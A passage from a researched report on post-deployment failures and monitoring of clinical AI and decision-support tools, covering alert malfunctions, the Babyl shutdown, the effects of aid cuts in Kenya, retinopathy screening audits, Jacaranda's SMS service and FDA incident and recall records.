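In one case, a hospital began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds. A model that still expected pounds would read a 70-kilogram adult's weight as 70 pounds, or about 32 kilograms, and any dose based on that weight would be too low.

In 37 of the 68 cases, the alert had never worked properly, so the fault did not come from poor maintenance, and a thorough test at launch might have caught it. The other 31 alerts worked at first and broke later.

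Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and staff found 17 by reviewing how often alerts appeared. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. Missing alerts are probably more common than this suggests, because users seldom report them. One hospital received no results for four days from an outside service that checks whether a scan is appropriate. Alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to zero and nobody complained, but an automatic check on the daily count detected the failure.

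### Searching 226 alerts for faults

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) looked for unknown faults at Oregon Health & Science University, a 576-bed hospital in Portland that uses a widely sold record system. One of them inspected five-year graphs of 226 alerts and found suspicious changes in 21.

To investigate a change, the team read the history of the rule, searched work logs and notices of system changes, and talked to the analysts who maintained the record system. Sometimes they also had to ask pharmacists or clinic staff. They confirmed four malfunctions, dismissed eight changes as expected, and could not classify the other nine.

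Neither analysts nor users had noticed any of the four confirmed malfunctions:

- An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin almost stopped after routine work on the drug list, because doctors began choosing a drug record that the rule did not cover.
- A reminder to vaccinate patients against flu before discharge stayed off for two winters. An analyst had to switch it on by hand each year and was on leave both times.
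- An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped when the record system retired the department it applied to.
- An alert for patients with coronary artery disease at least doubled in frequency after an edit that should have reduced it. Nobody could explain why.

The nine unclassified changes show why old faults are hard to trace. Some had happened years earlier, and the record system had overwritten previous versions of the rules. Kassakian and colleagues could have mapped every element of each rule, but judged this too expensive. They think several of the nine were probably real malfunctions.

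They estimate from the four confirmed cases that a hospital with more than 200 alerts would find one or two malfunctions a year. If all nine unclassified changes were also malfunctions, the figure would be nearly four. Even that could be too low, because an alert that was wrong from its first day may produce a steady graph.

The team also tested whether control charts could replace the expert's review. The charts worked for 154 of the alerts and flagged 62 of them, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had found suspicious. Only three of the 62 were confirmed malfunctions. Over five years, that averages about one alert to investigate each month and one confirmed malfunction every 20 months.

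Finding out why a count had changed took more work than noticing the change. A clinic with a single AI tool has only one graph to check, and a nurse could do that in a minute. But if the count fell by half, the nurse might have no analyst or pharmacist to ask why. Saving a dated copy of the settings whenever someone changes them would take almost no effort and would make the cause easier to find.

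### When Babylon closed in Rwanda

The analyst's leave in Oregon was temporary, but suppliers, funders and engineers can leave for good. Detailed accounts of how a clinical tool performed afterwards in a low-resource clinic are hard to find. Babyl's closure in Rwanda is a well-known case of a supplier's collapse, but it shows something different.

Babyl was a subsidiary of the British company Babylon Health. Patients consulted nurses and doctors by phone, and the platform booked appointments with remote doctors based on how severe their symptoms were. In March 2020 the company signed a ten-year partnership with the Rwandan government, allAfrica reports. By December 2021 it had over two million registered users and handled up to 4,000 consultations a day, according to a company statement on Business Wire.

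The parent company failed in August 2023 for reasons that had little to do with Rwanda. Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that a rescue deal collapsed and an American client, Centene, then cancelled most of its contracts, which had made up nearly half of Babylon's US business. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* quotes an initial statement from Babyl that it was still operating. The health ministry discussed how to keep the service going, but it stopped in September.

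Many people in Rwanda lost a convenient way to reach a doctor when the digital health service closed, and some probably delayed care or travelled further for it. ICTworks writes that a fifth of the population lost access overnight, but that figure counts registered users, some of whom may never have had a consultation, and the service ran for some weeks after the rescue deal collapsed. Evidence on whether users' health suffered is hard to find.

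Babyl shut down rather than continuing to run without upkeep, so patients who called and got no answer knew they had to go elsewhere. Software installed in the clinics might have kept sorting patients after the company's engineers had gone, and staff would have had less reason to look for advice elsewhere.

### The 2025 US aid cuts

In January 2025 the US government froze almost all of its foreign aid, which ended some services and left others running with less support. Kenya was badly exposed because US money paid for about 41,500 health workers, 18% of the total, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *The System is Folding in on Itself* (2025). US money also paid for most of the country's health record systems.

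One of these, KenyaEMR, holds the records of people in HIV care and includes two machine learning models. The first estimates how likely a person is to test positive for HIV, so staff can decide whom to test. Data for Impact's *Integration of Machine Learning HIV Risk Scoring Model into KenyaEMR* (2022) describes the project under which Palladium, a US-funded contractor, developed it. In the data reported by *Improving case finding efficiency through use of machine learning in Kenya*, the 10% of people with the highest scores accounted for 62% of positive tests. The second model flags patients who are likely to interrupt their treatment, so staff can contact them first.

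Without maintenance, the two models would probably fail in different ways. The HIV-testing model can run offline, so a clinic could keep using it indefinitely, relying on patterns learned from old patient data. The treatment model's scores come from a central data warehouse, according to KenyaHMIS's user guide, *Using KenyaEMR Machine Learning* (2023). If the warehouse stopped working, clinics would get no new scores, and staff might keep relying on old ones.

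There is good evidence that support for KenyaEMR weakened. Muchangi (2025), in *Duale wants health data moved to local servers*, quotes a March 2025 health ministry report that KenyaEMR and six other platforms "now suffer from maintenance gaps". Officials also lost back-end access to the underlying data. In April the ministry responded to privacy concerns by saying that patient data were secure and unaffected by the freeze, but in June officials working on HIV still lacked full access to US-supported systems. Both accounts can be true, because records can be secure even when nobody can compare a model's scores with patients' outcomes.

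The treatment model apparently survived the cuts, since slides from a November 2025 meeting of CQUIN (2025), a network of HIV programmes, present it as part of KenyaEMR. There is no evidence that either model gave worse advice after the cuts, or that either kept working well.

Physicians for Human Rights found that people with HIV who used to collect three months of drugs at a time were now getting two weeks' supply. They had to visit far more often, while clinics had fewer staff to see them. A missed visit would no longer mean the same thing, so a model trained on the old pattern could misjudge who was about to stop treatment, which is a specific reason to check it. The cuts may have made the model less accurate while also removing people who could have corrected it.

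The US funding freeze disrupted tuberculosis screening more visibly. NBC Los Angeles reports that USAID, the US aid agency, had funded portable X-ray systems with AI for places without radiologists. Stop TB Partnership's *Rapid assessment on the Impact of US Government Funding Freeze*, which draws on reports from 12 countries, records that Bangladesh suspended field operations for 26 portable X-ray systems. Active screening stopped in 27 districts of Pakistan and in half of Cambodia, where the assessment estimates that 100,000 people missed screening and some 10,000 tuberculosis cases were at risk of going undetected. The assessment gives no figure for how much of this screening used AI.

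Some AI screening in Bangladesh continued. PBS's *Fight against tuberculosis stalls in Bangladesh as U.S. cuts aid* describes how radiographer Sultana Amin still X-rayed 50 to 100 people a day in rural areas and used AI to score the images. She counted 120 people with suspected tuberculosis in July, but that figure, like the one from Delhi, doesn't include missed cases.

The laboratories and data systems around such software also lost support. According to the Stop TB assessment, Bangladesh lost consultants on digital tools and an upgrade to its tuberculosis reporting system stalled, while Nigeria's purchase of 134,000 Xpert tests stopped. In Kenya, Physicians for Human Rights found testing machines idle for lack of chemicals. A programme that cannot run tests can still score X-rays, but it cannot confirm that the people it flags are sick or test people who score below the threshold.

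The cuts harmed people. A Kenyan nurse told Physicians for Human Rights that HIV infections among newborns, which had nearly disappeared, were returning. But the cuts removed drugs, staff and transport at the same time as technical support, so nobody can say how much of the harm, if any, came from neglected software. *Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes for prevention*, a study of four African countries, has the same limitation.

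The loss of data also made the damage harder to see. Samuel (2026) reports in *Counting the Costs of Global HIV Funding Disruptions* that Jennifer Kates of the health policy organisation KFF told a conference that some of the systems for measuring the impact "had been taken down". Some of the remaining systems no longer had staff who could use them.

### Where case reports come from

The Brigham investigation needed source code, years of alert counts, backup tapes and developers who could explain their work. Of the 14 sites in the later collection, all in the United States, eight were academic medical centres, four were large health networks and only two were community hospitals. A clinic that keeps no record of its tool's outputs could have the amiodarone fault for ten years and lack the evidence to report it.

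The scarcity of cases from poor clinics therefore doesn't mean that their systems rarely fail. We also can't conclude that they fail often, because collections of failures leave out the tools that worked. Oregon's search avoided this problem by covering every active alert of one type, but the resulting rate describes only one well-staffed hospital and its hand-written rules.

Case reports also favour faults with a single clear cause, such as a changed code. When a model gets slightly worse every year because its patients change, investigators have no date to look up and no edit to reverse. Even when changes were sudden, the Oregon team could not explain nine of the 21 it found. The reports that exist from poorer places, such as one of a processing fault at Jacaranda Health in Kenya, tend to come from organisations that were already monitoring their systems.

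## Deployments that were monitored after launch

Some organisations have kept measuring how their AI systems perform after installation and published the results. Several of these systems screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A health worker photographs the back of each eye, software grades the damage, and patients with serious disease go on to see an ophthalmologist.

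### Early trouble in Thai clinics

Google developed one such program and worked with Thailand's health ministry to study its use in clinics in two provinces (Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and found that local conditions affected how well the software worked (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

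*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) summarises the main problems. The developers had trained the software on high-quality images, and it could not handle the poorer ones from the clinics. Some clinics had no suitable room for taking photographs. The pupil opens wide only in the dark, so a photograph taken in a bright room may show too little of the retina unless staff use dilating drops. Slow internet connections caused further problems. Testing the software on stored, high-quality photographs would not have revealed any of these problems.

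These problems date from the software's first years in use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, found that the software was 94.7% accurate at detecting vision-threatening disease. However, retina specialists also read every photograph in the study, a safeguard that most district clinics could not afford.

### A check after 600,000 patients

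Aravind Eye Hospitals, a specialist group in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, uses the same software under the name ARDA. The software had screened about 600,000 patients there by the time *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported on its accuracy.

Every quarter or so, the team drew a random sample of about 400 photographs from everyone who used the software, including Aravind's patients. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph. The published results cover 4,537 Aravind patients at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023, just under 1% of those screened. Because the sample was random, it included people the software had passed as healthy, so the team could count missed cases.

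| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | Any sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gradable photographs | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Cases that would have gone without a referral | 0% | 3.7% |

(Proliferative retinopathy is the most advanced stage. Sight-threatening disease also includes diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.)

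The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not. The positive predictive value for severe disease is only about 50% because severe disease is rare. Of 1,000 people with readable photographs, 37 have severe disease. The software flags 36 of them, along with about 35 people who don't have it.

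The software graded four severe cases as moderate, so its sensitivity was below 100%. Every severe case would still have been referred, because Aravind also refers moderate cases and anyone whose photograph the software cannot grade. But the sample contained only 146 severe cases. Even if 2% of severe cases generally went without a referral, a sample of that size would include none of them about one time in twenty.

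The software missed some macular oedema. If it failed to refer 3.7% of all sight-threatening cases among 600,000 patients, it would have missed roughly 2,000 people. The real number may be lower, because the check used one photograph per patient and the software may have flagged the other eye.

The check probably makes the software look somewhat better than it is. Brant and colleagues left out photographs that the three graders could not agree on, and those are likely to be the hardest. They also pooled the results from all four and a half years. The sample contains about eight severe cases per quarter and three per site, so a few bad months or a faulty camera at one clinic could go unnoticed in the pooled results.

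In an earlier Thai study that Brant and colleagues list for comparison, the same software caught 95.0% of sight-threatening cases in a group's first screening and 90.1% in the second. The drop may reflect a change in the patients rather than a fault in the software. If people diagnosed in the first round went for treatment, the second round would have contained a larger share of new and mild cases, which are harder to detect.

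Even with these weaknesses, the Aravind check is good evidence that a maintained system can stay accurate in ordinary use. It covers several years, three makes of camera and many rural patients, and its results resemble those of earlier studies. It cannot show that monitoring kept the software accurate, because it had no unmonitored comparison group.

The check also depended on resources that few clinics have. Specialists graded each of 4,537 photographs three times, which took more than 13,600 readings. Employees of Google and its sister company Verily, which supply the software, worked on the study with Aravind's doctors and so helped to assess their own companies' product. Aravind provided technicians, dilating drops for patients whose first photographs failed, ophthalmologists who reviewed some cases remotely, and hospitals that could treat the people it referred. Brant and colleagues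 call the process costly but give no figure.

Unreadable photographs remained a problem despite good maintenance. The software rejected 20.9% of the sample, while the specialists rejected 13.1%. Among people over 60, the software rejected about a third. A healthy person whose photograph is rejected can be sent to a specialist unnecessarily.

### Several products in Indian public clinics

A clinic that buys a different product cannot assume it will get similar results. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues invited five companies to test their software on patients in and around the north Indian city of Chandigarh (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 2025). One declined, and another dropped out after its product, which had US regulatory approval, raised too many false alarms in early results.

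The other three products graded photographs of 500 eyes from 250 people. Their sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% and their specificity from 14% to 96%. One product reported retinopathy in 446 eyes, while the reference grader found it in 133. The team chose a product with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%, and the company spent four months improving it.

The team then installed the product at a community health centre in Punjab and tested it on 343 patients between February and June 2022. The paper's reported sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy cannot be right, because the software flagged only 124 eyes and human graders found disease in 189. The figures are consistent if the paper swapped sensitivity and specificity, which would make the sensitivity 64.7%. For disease serious enough to refer, sensitivity was 78.9%. The software found only about nine of the 34 eyes with macular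 oedema.

Unlike ARDA, this product accepted almost every photograph. Human graders judged 50 eyes unreadable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the software rejected only four eyes in total. Accepting poor photographs reduces referrals, but a patient may be told she is healthy based on a picture that barely shows her retina.

Duggal and colleagues measured agreement between the software and the graders each month, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose from 0 in February to 0.71 in June, which they attribute partly to better photographs as the optometrist gained practice. The optometrist had already received 15 days of training and worked in a specially darkened room. If such a person left, accuracy might fall again even if the software didn't change.

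The biggest loss of patients came after the screening. The team tried to phone 64 people with referrals and reached 28. Only nine of the 28 had followed the advice, and five of those nine had gone to places without eye care. Eleven said they had been busy with the harvest. A clinic that monitored only the software's accuracy would not have known how few people reached eye care.

### Slow replies in Ghana

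Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), the service began by sending appointment reminders, and mothers replied with questions. Nurses answered each question individually at first, but the service now receives about 15,000 a day. Jacaranda writes in its competition entry, MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, that a language model answers common questions and passes riskier ones to nurses.

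Jacaranda began a pilot in Ghana in 2022, according to Ghana News Agency's *GHS, Jacaranda deploy AI tool for maternal care* (2026). Reply times there later rose over one month from under 2 seconds to a peak of 45 seconds. Williams summarises Jacaranda's account of what went wrong in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (2026).

The usual outage monitors showed nothing wrong, because every server was still running. But the servers were receiving 1.5 to 2 times as much work as they could handle. Engineers traced the extra work to incomplete records. About 5% of the 27,000 mothers enrolled in Ghana had no recorded pregnancy status. The system could not finish processing their records, so it kept retrying, which slowed the service for everyone.

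A small number of faulty records can double the workload. If each of 27,000 mothers' records normally needs one attempt, trying 1,350 of them 21 times each raises the total to 54,000 attempts. Jacaranda fixed the loop, and the workload returned to normal.

A 45-second wait for a text message is unlikely to hurt anyone, and Williams reports no harm to mothers. The delay was useful mainly as a warning of overload, which could have worsened as enrolment grew. The missing data may have mattered more to the 1,350 women than the delay did, because PROMPTS matches its messages to the stage of pregnancy.

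Jacaranda noticed the slowdown because it tracks a set of simple measurements that it calls the Health Score:

- how long enrolment takes;
- how many mothers consent;
- how many messages arrive;
- how many questions the helpdesk resolves;
- how long data take to pass between the messaging system, the model and the helpdesk.

None of these needs a doctor, but they can't show whether an answer was medically correct. PROMPTS also asks mothers whether it has answered their question, but a mother may be satisfied with a wrong answer. In the AI Consult study, patients given the wrong medicines may also have been satisfied.

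A second repair dealt with delays. In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months, many of them repeats sent because replies were slow. This happened when the model had low confidence in an answer and passed the question to the human helpdesk. Jacaranda retrained the model on more topics so that it could answer more questions itself, and replies became faster. But handovers are a safeguard, so reducing them calls for checking that the model's new answers are correct as well as fast.

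PROMPTS costs about $2.50 per mother over the whole time she uses it, according to a presentation that Williams cites. That figure covers the whole service. Jacaranda can spread the cost of its engineers over 4.4 million mothers in four countries, while a hospital with its own chatbot might have only 2,000 patients to spread it over.

### Sharing the analysts

Hospitals could share a monitoring team. In federated monitoring, each hospital processes its own images and sends only summary statistics to a central team, so patients' data stay on site. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated this at two large British NHS trusts by running 1,462 stored chest X-rays through two commercial AI products as if the patients had just arrived.

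FAMOS monitors AI products without needing confirmed diagnoses. It looks for unusual images, tracks how often each product reports each finding, and records how often human readers accept the results. At the first trust, it flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and most had a visible cause such as poor positioning or an implant. It also flagged changes in how often the products reported four findings. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the team ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The team did not deliberately introduce a fault, so the study cannot show whether FAMOS would detect a failing product.

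At the second trust, trainee radiologists, who did the reviews around their clinical duties, accepted about 70% of the AI's results at the start and about 83% by the tenth session, according to the fitted trend. Experienced radiographers at the first trust, who had time set aside, showed no such rise. The trainees may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Luis and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no confirmed diagnoses.

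The monitoring system also had a maintenance failure. It kept raw data for only 30 days, and nobody extracted the second trust's data in time, so the team could not analyse that trust's images or AI outputs. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform. The study did not measure costs or staffing, which a health ministry would need to know before adopting the system.

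Federated monitoring could suit poor hospitals if a ministry or a group of hospitals paid for the central team. Each site would need digital images, a local computer and someone to act on warnings. The comparison with human readers would be impossible in clinics that have none.

### Free software and its costs

PACS-AI is a free platform that lets a hospital run imaging models on its own computers, record which version ran and collect doctors' ratings. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that six Canadian hospitals have installed it. Four use it mainly to analyse old images. The paper's usage figures come only from the Montreal Heart Institute.

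Over about six weeks in 2026, 92 of 607 attempts to run three heart models in Montreal failed. In every failed attempt, the PACS-AI platform had retrieved an imaging study without the type of image the model needed. The platform displays a reason whenever a model does not run, which makes it harder to mistake a missing result for a normal one.

Doctors rated only 14.9% of the models' reports, and 78.1% of those ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating the 78.1% as a measure of accuracy, because doctors are more likely to review cases that the models flagged or got wrong.

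The software is free, but each hospital has to connect it to its own image archive and network, and needs access to graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. The team found daily operations harder than working on the models. A district hospital without reliable power or IT staff is unlikely to be able to run the platform.

The PACS-AI team found that the same model could give different results with different versions of a programming library, so it supplies each model with ten test cases. Staff check that the new installation reproduces the expected results. A clinic could easily do the same for its own software by keeping ten test images and rerunning them after every update. This would catch a large change in scores, though ten images are too few to measure accuracy.

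### What it takes to look after one model

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how Mayo Clinic in Minnesota monitors Control Tower, a model it has used since 2018 to predict which hospital patients need palliative care. Four members of the data science team take turns monitoring it, a month at a time. On Mondays and Thursdays, the person on duty spends 5 to 10 minutes looking at graphs of the model's scores, its inputs, missing data and the number of predictions.

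These checks take 9 to 17 hours a year. Most of the work is in building the monitoring screens, which took the team six months, and in fixing the problems found, which requires IT staff and data scientists. The team's sample of logged errors includes 14 from between August 2019 and May 2023, many of them caused by databases, servers or software updates rather than by the model.

In one case, the number of troponin tests, which detect heart damage, seemed to be falling because the laboratory had adopted a new test code that the model did not recognise. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input. A similar fault lasted 39 months at the Boston hospital whose thyroid alert relied on an outdated drug code.

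Mayo was also briefly short-staffed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it put some IT staff on leave. Faults that used to take less than a day to fix took up to a week. The model was down for longer, but people knew it was down. The team uses a colour code to tell clinicians about problems, with yellow for scores that may be out of date and red for a tool they should not use.

Even this team never checked whether the model's predictions were right. It had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but other projects took priority. The team instead tracked the predicted risks, which rose slightly but steadily over two years. Without outcome data, it could not tell whether patients had become sicker or the model had drifted.

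*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mayo's radiology department started deploying its own algorithms in 2019 but began monitoring them in earnest only in spring 2024. Before that, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

A weekly email listing how many times each algorithm had run then showed that two had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. The team corrected the routing. In the other, a change in the hospital's systems had cut the algorithm off, and the team retired it because another model could do the same job.

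### What a district hospital could manage

None of these accounts gives a separate price for monitoring, but they show what staff and equipment each approach needs.

| Approach | Staff | Data and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist audit, as at Aravind | Three ophthalmologists for each photograph | Stored photographs from many sites |
| Service measurements, as at Jacaranda | Engineers who can trace and repair faults | Time-stamped message records |
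| Federated monitoring | A central team, and local staff to act on warnings | Digital images and a local computer |
| PACS-AI | IT staff to install and run it | An image archive and powerful graphics processors |
| Control Tower at Mayo | Four data scientists on a rota, with IT support | Electronic records and a monitoring platform |

A typical district hospital could not meet all the requirements of any of these deployments on its own, but it could adopt some of the simpler checks. A nurse or clerk could record each week how many people the software assessed and how many it flagged, time a few chatbot replies, and rerun ten stored images after an update. The hospital could also put a sign on the machine using Mayo's colour codes. This might take 20 minutes a week, about as long as Mayo's checks. The Manila tuberculosis programme used similarly simple counts to adjust its threshold.

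Staff turnover makes even this difficult. Gavi's *How adaptive AI is helping stretched health systems do more with less*, an article by employees of an AI supplier, describes staff in sub-Saharan Africa leaving faster than training can replace their knowledge. The instructions would therefore have to be simple enough for a new employee to follow, and include the phone number of someone who can investigate when a count looks wrong.

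Detecting a gradual rise in missed cases still requires confirmed diagnoses, and Aravind's method of collecting them works only on a large scale. The health centre in Punjab screened 343 people in about four and a half months, or roughly 900 a year, so a 1% sample would contain about nine people a year. If severe retinopathy were as common there as at Aravind, the sample would include one severe case about every three years.

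A small clinic would therefore have to test a much larger share of its patients or pool its data with others. A supplier that serves hundreds of clinics could organise this more easily, as Google and Verily did for Aravind. A buyer could require this monitoring in the contract, with random samples of people the software passed as healthy and separate results for each site. But the supplier would be judging its own product, so someone else should choose the sample or check the grades.

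### Who publishes monitoring results

Programmes that publish monitoring results tend to have engineers, researchers or an attentive supplier who help keep the system working, so Aravind's results cannot be generalised to all clinics that use AI to screen eyes. Brant and colleagues believed theirs was the first large report of its kind for any approved AI product in ophthalmology, seven years after US regulators cleared the first such product.

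Poor results are also less likely to be published. In the Indian comparison, one company refused to take part and another left after doing badly. Duggal and colleagues name the three companies that stayed but label their results only as AI 1, AI 2 and AI 3, so a clinic that already owns one of these products cannot tell whether it has the one that found disease in 89% of eyes.

Organisations that monitor their deployments can also look worse than those that don't, because their failures are more likely to be documented. Jacaranda measured its reply times and found a slowdown in Ghana. Mayo's radiology team counted how often its algorithms ran and found that two had stopped.

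A fairer estimate would come from choosing clinics at random from a supplier's customer list and checking every one, including those that had stopped using the software. Until someone does this, the Aravind results show what is possible with support from a specialist hospital and an active supplier, but they are weak evidence about clinics that have the same software without either kind of support.

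## Regulators' records and surveys of who maintains AI systems

Published monitoring results come from organisations that chose to look for problems. Regulators' records should be less selective, because the law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents even when no researcher is monitoring the system. Surveys and interviews cover who does the upkeep, which incident records leave out.

### How regulators learn about problems

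Researchers have mostly studied the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI products, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the FDA's rules for reporting incidents with medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use a device must report certain incidents. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. An incident can count even if the user made the mistake. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, or five if they have to act quickly to protect the public. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

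A manufacturer that finds a fault may recall the product, which can mean taking it back or correcting it on site. In Europe, manufacturers also have to issue field safety notices, which tell users what is wrong and what the company is doing about it.

Some manufacturers also plan follow-up studies, either by choice or because the FDA requires them, but many are not completed. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* tracked 204 studies of 28 devices, such as implants, that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. These devices treat patients and the research did not concern AI, so the findings serve only as a comparison. By January 2020, researchers had completed 113 of the studies (55%) and reported final results for 75 (37%). The completion rate was higher among studies the FDA required (25 of 33).

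The median time from the start of a study to its final results was 5.1 years. The withdrawn language models in Facchini's audit lasted 18 months at most, so a five-year study of an AI product would often describe a version that nobody uses any more.

### Why gradual decline goes unreported

Incident reports suit faults that are visible in a single case, such as a pump that stops. Babic and colleagues show why faulty predictions are harder to detect this way. If a model gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, it has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. An incident report describes one event, so it cannot show this error, which is visible only when the 100 results are examined together.

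Several things also have to happen before a missed diagnosis is reported. Suppose half of the people whose tuberculosis a van misses are diagnosed elsewhere, a clinician connects one in five of those diagnoses with the earlier X-ray, and one in ten of those clinicians files a report. The regulator would then receive a report for one missed case in 100. In the reconstruction from KwaZulu-Natal, a programme that kept its threshold at 40 found 22 fewer cases with version 7 of its software than with version 6. At these invented rates, the chance that those 22 cases would produce even one report is about 20%, and the report would describe one wrong result rather than a change of version.

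The true rates are unknown, but the health workers in Kano seldom reported their AI adviser's errors. Babic and colleagues describe a tool so unhelpful that doctors stop looking at it. The doctors have no reason to call that a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the regulator may never learn of it.

Doctors in Britain have raised the same concern about software that would report normal chest X-rays by itself. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that hospitals could no longer compare the software's readings with a radiologist's, and that incident reports are too rare to replace that comparison. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software labels normal.

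British rules currently require a human to sign off each report, so the problem is still hypothetical in Britain. A tuberculosis programme that adopted computer-aided detection because it had no radiologist already faces the problem, and may have to send its sample of images to radiologists at another hospital.

### What the US records contain

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Nearly two-thirds concerned two kinds of product, a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood-glucose meter that works with a phone app (275). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, which is hard to reconcile with their table, where the four most-reported product types account for 82%. Even if the lower figure is right, the database contains very little about most AI products.

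The paper does not conclude that the two products with the most reports are unsafe. Their makers may report more diligently, and nobody knows how many times patients used each device, so report rates cannot be calculated. A low count does not show that a product is safe either. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached their intended recipients.

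None of the 943 reports recorded where the event happened, and 32% had no date. A regulator therefore cannot use them to tell whether faults are more common in small clinics than in large hospitals, or whether faults increased after a particular update.

The labels can also be misleading. The database listed two deaths, but both reports indicated that the device was not to blame. In another case, a hospital patient had a negative result from software that assesses blood flow to the heart, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury and later traced the false result to one of its analysts, not to the software.

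Recalls are rare too. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports a recall rate of 5.8% for devices cleared up to July 2023, lower than the rate for comparable devices without AI. The lower rate could mean that AI devices are safer or that their faults are harder to see.

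Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. They counted a recall once for each device it covered, so a single fault could appear several times. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that reach the US market by the same route. Faults that appear this early are more likely to come from the original design than from neglect. The researchers also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. Their figures therefore omit cases where a manufacturer used such an update to replace a drifting model, or to release a sound new version whose scores no longer matched its customers' thresholds.

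At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared recalls with safety reports. They searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices of 18 European countries.

| Where the team found a report or notice | Devices | Recalled |
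|---|---|---|
| Both the US and European records | 16 | 8 |
| European records only | 25 | 7 |
| US records only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Just over half of the 43 recalled devices had no report or notice in either set of records. The team searched by product and manufacturer name, so it may have missed some records. But if a device can be faulty enough to be recalled and still have no incident report, the absence of reports for the other 804 devices is weak evidence that they work well.

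The most common problem, found in 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was with how people used them. This category includes use that differs from what the manufacturer expected, so it might cover a clinic that applies an old threshold to new software. Ren and colleagues did not separate such cases from the rest.

For a clinic choosing a product, the most useful finding may be the link between recalls and a lack of clinical evidence before launch. The FDA recalls covered 2.6% of devices with a published clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one, but the link became too uncertain to rely on after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Lee and colleagues found a clearer link, with the odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

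### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues, who argue for formal monitoring, write that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They cite a review whose 2024 preprint, by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, is titled *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*.

For their review, Muralidharan and colleagues read the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. In 62 of the summaries (9.0%), they found a prospective study for post-market surveillance, one that follows the product's performance forward in time. They did not count surveillance plans.

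The review does not show that 91% of AI tools go unmonitored, or that the other 9% are well looked after. A manufacturer whose summary lists no study may still have a monitoring plan in its confidential files, or may track complaints and errors without running a study, and it must by law report serious incidents in any case. A study that does appear in a summary may never finish, as happened with many of the follow-up studies of high-risk devices.

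Buyers such as hospital managers can learn little from public documents. About one in 11 of the 692 product summaries included a follow-up study, and only 14 (2.0%) dealt with how to report possible harm to users.

### Duties after launch

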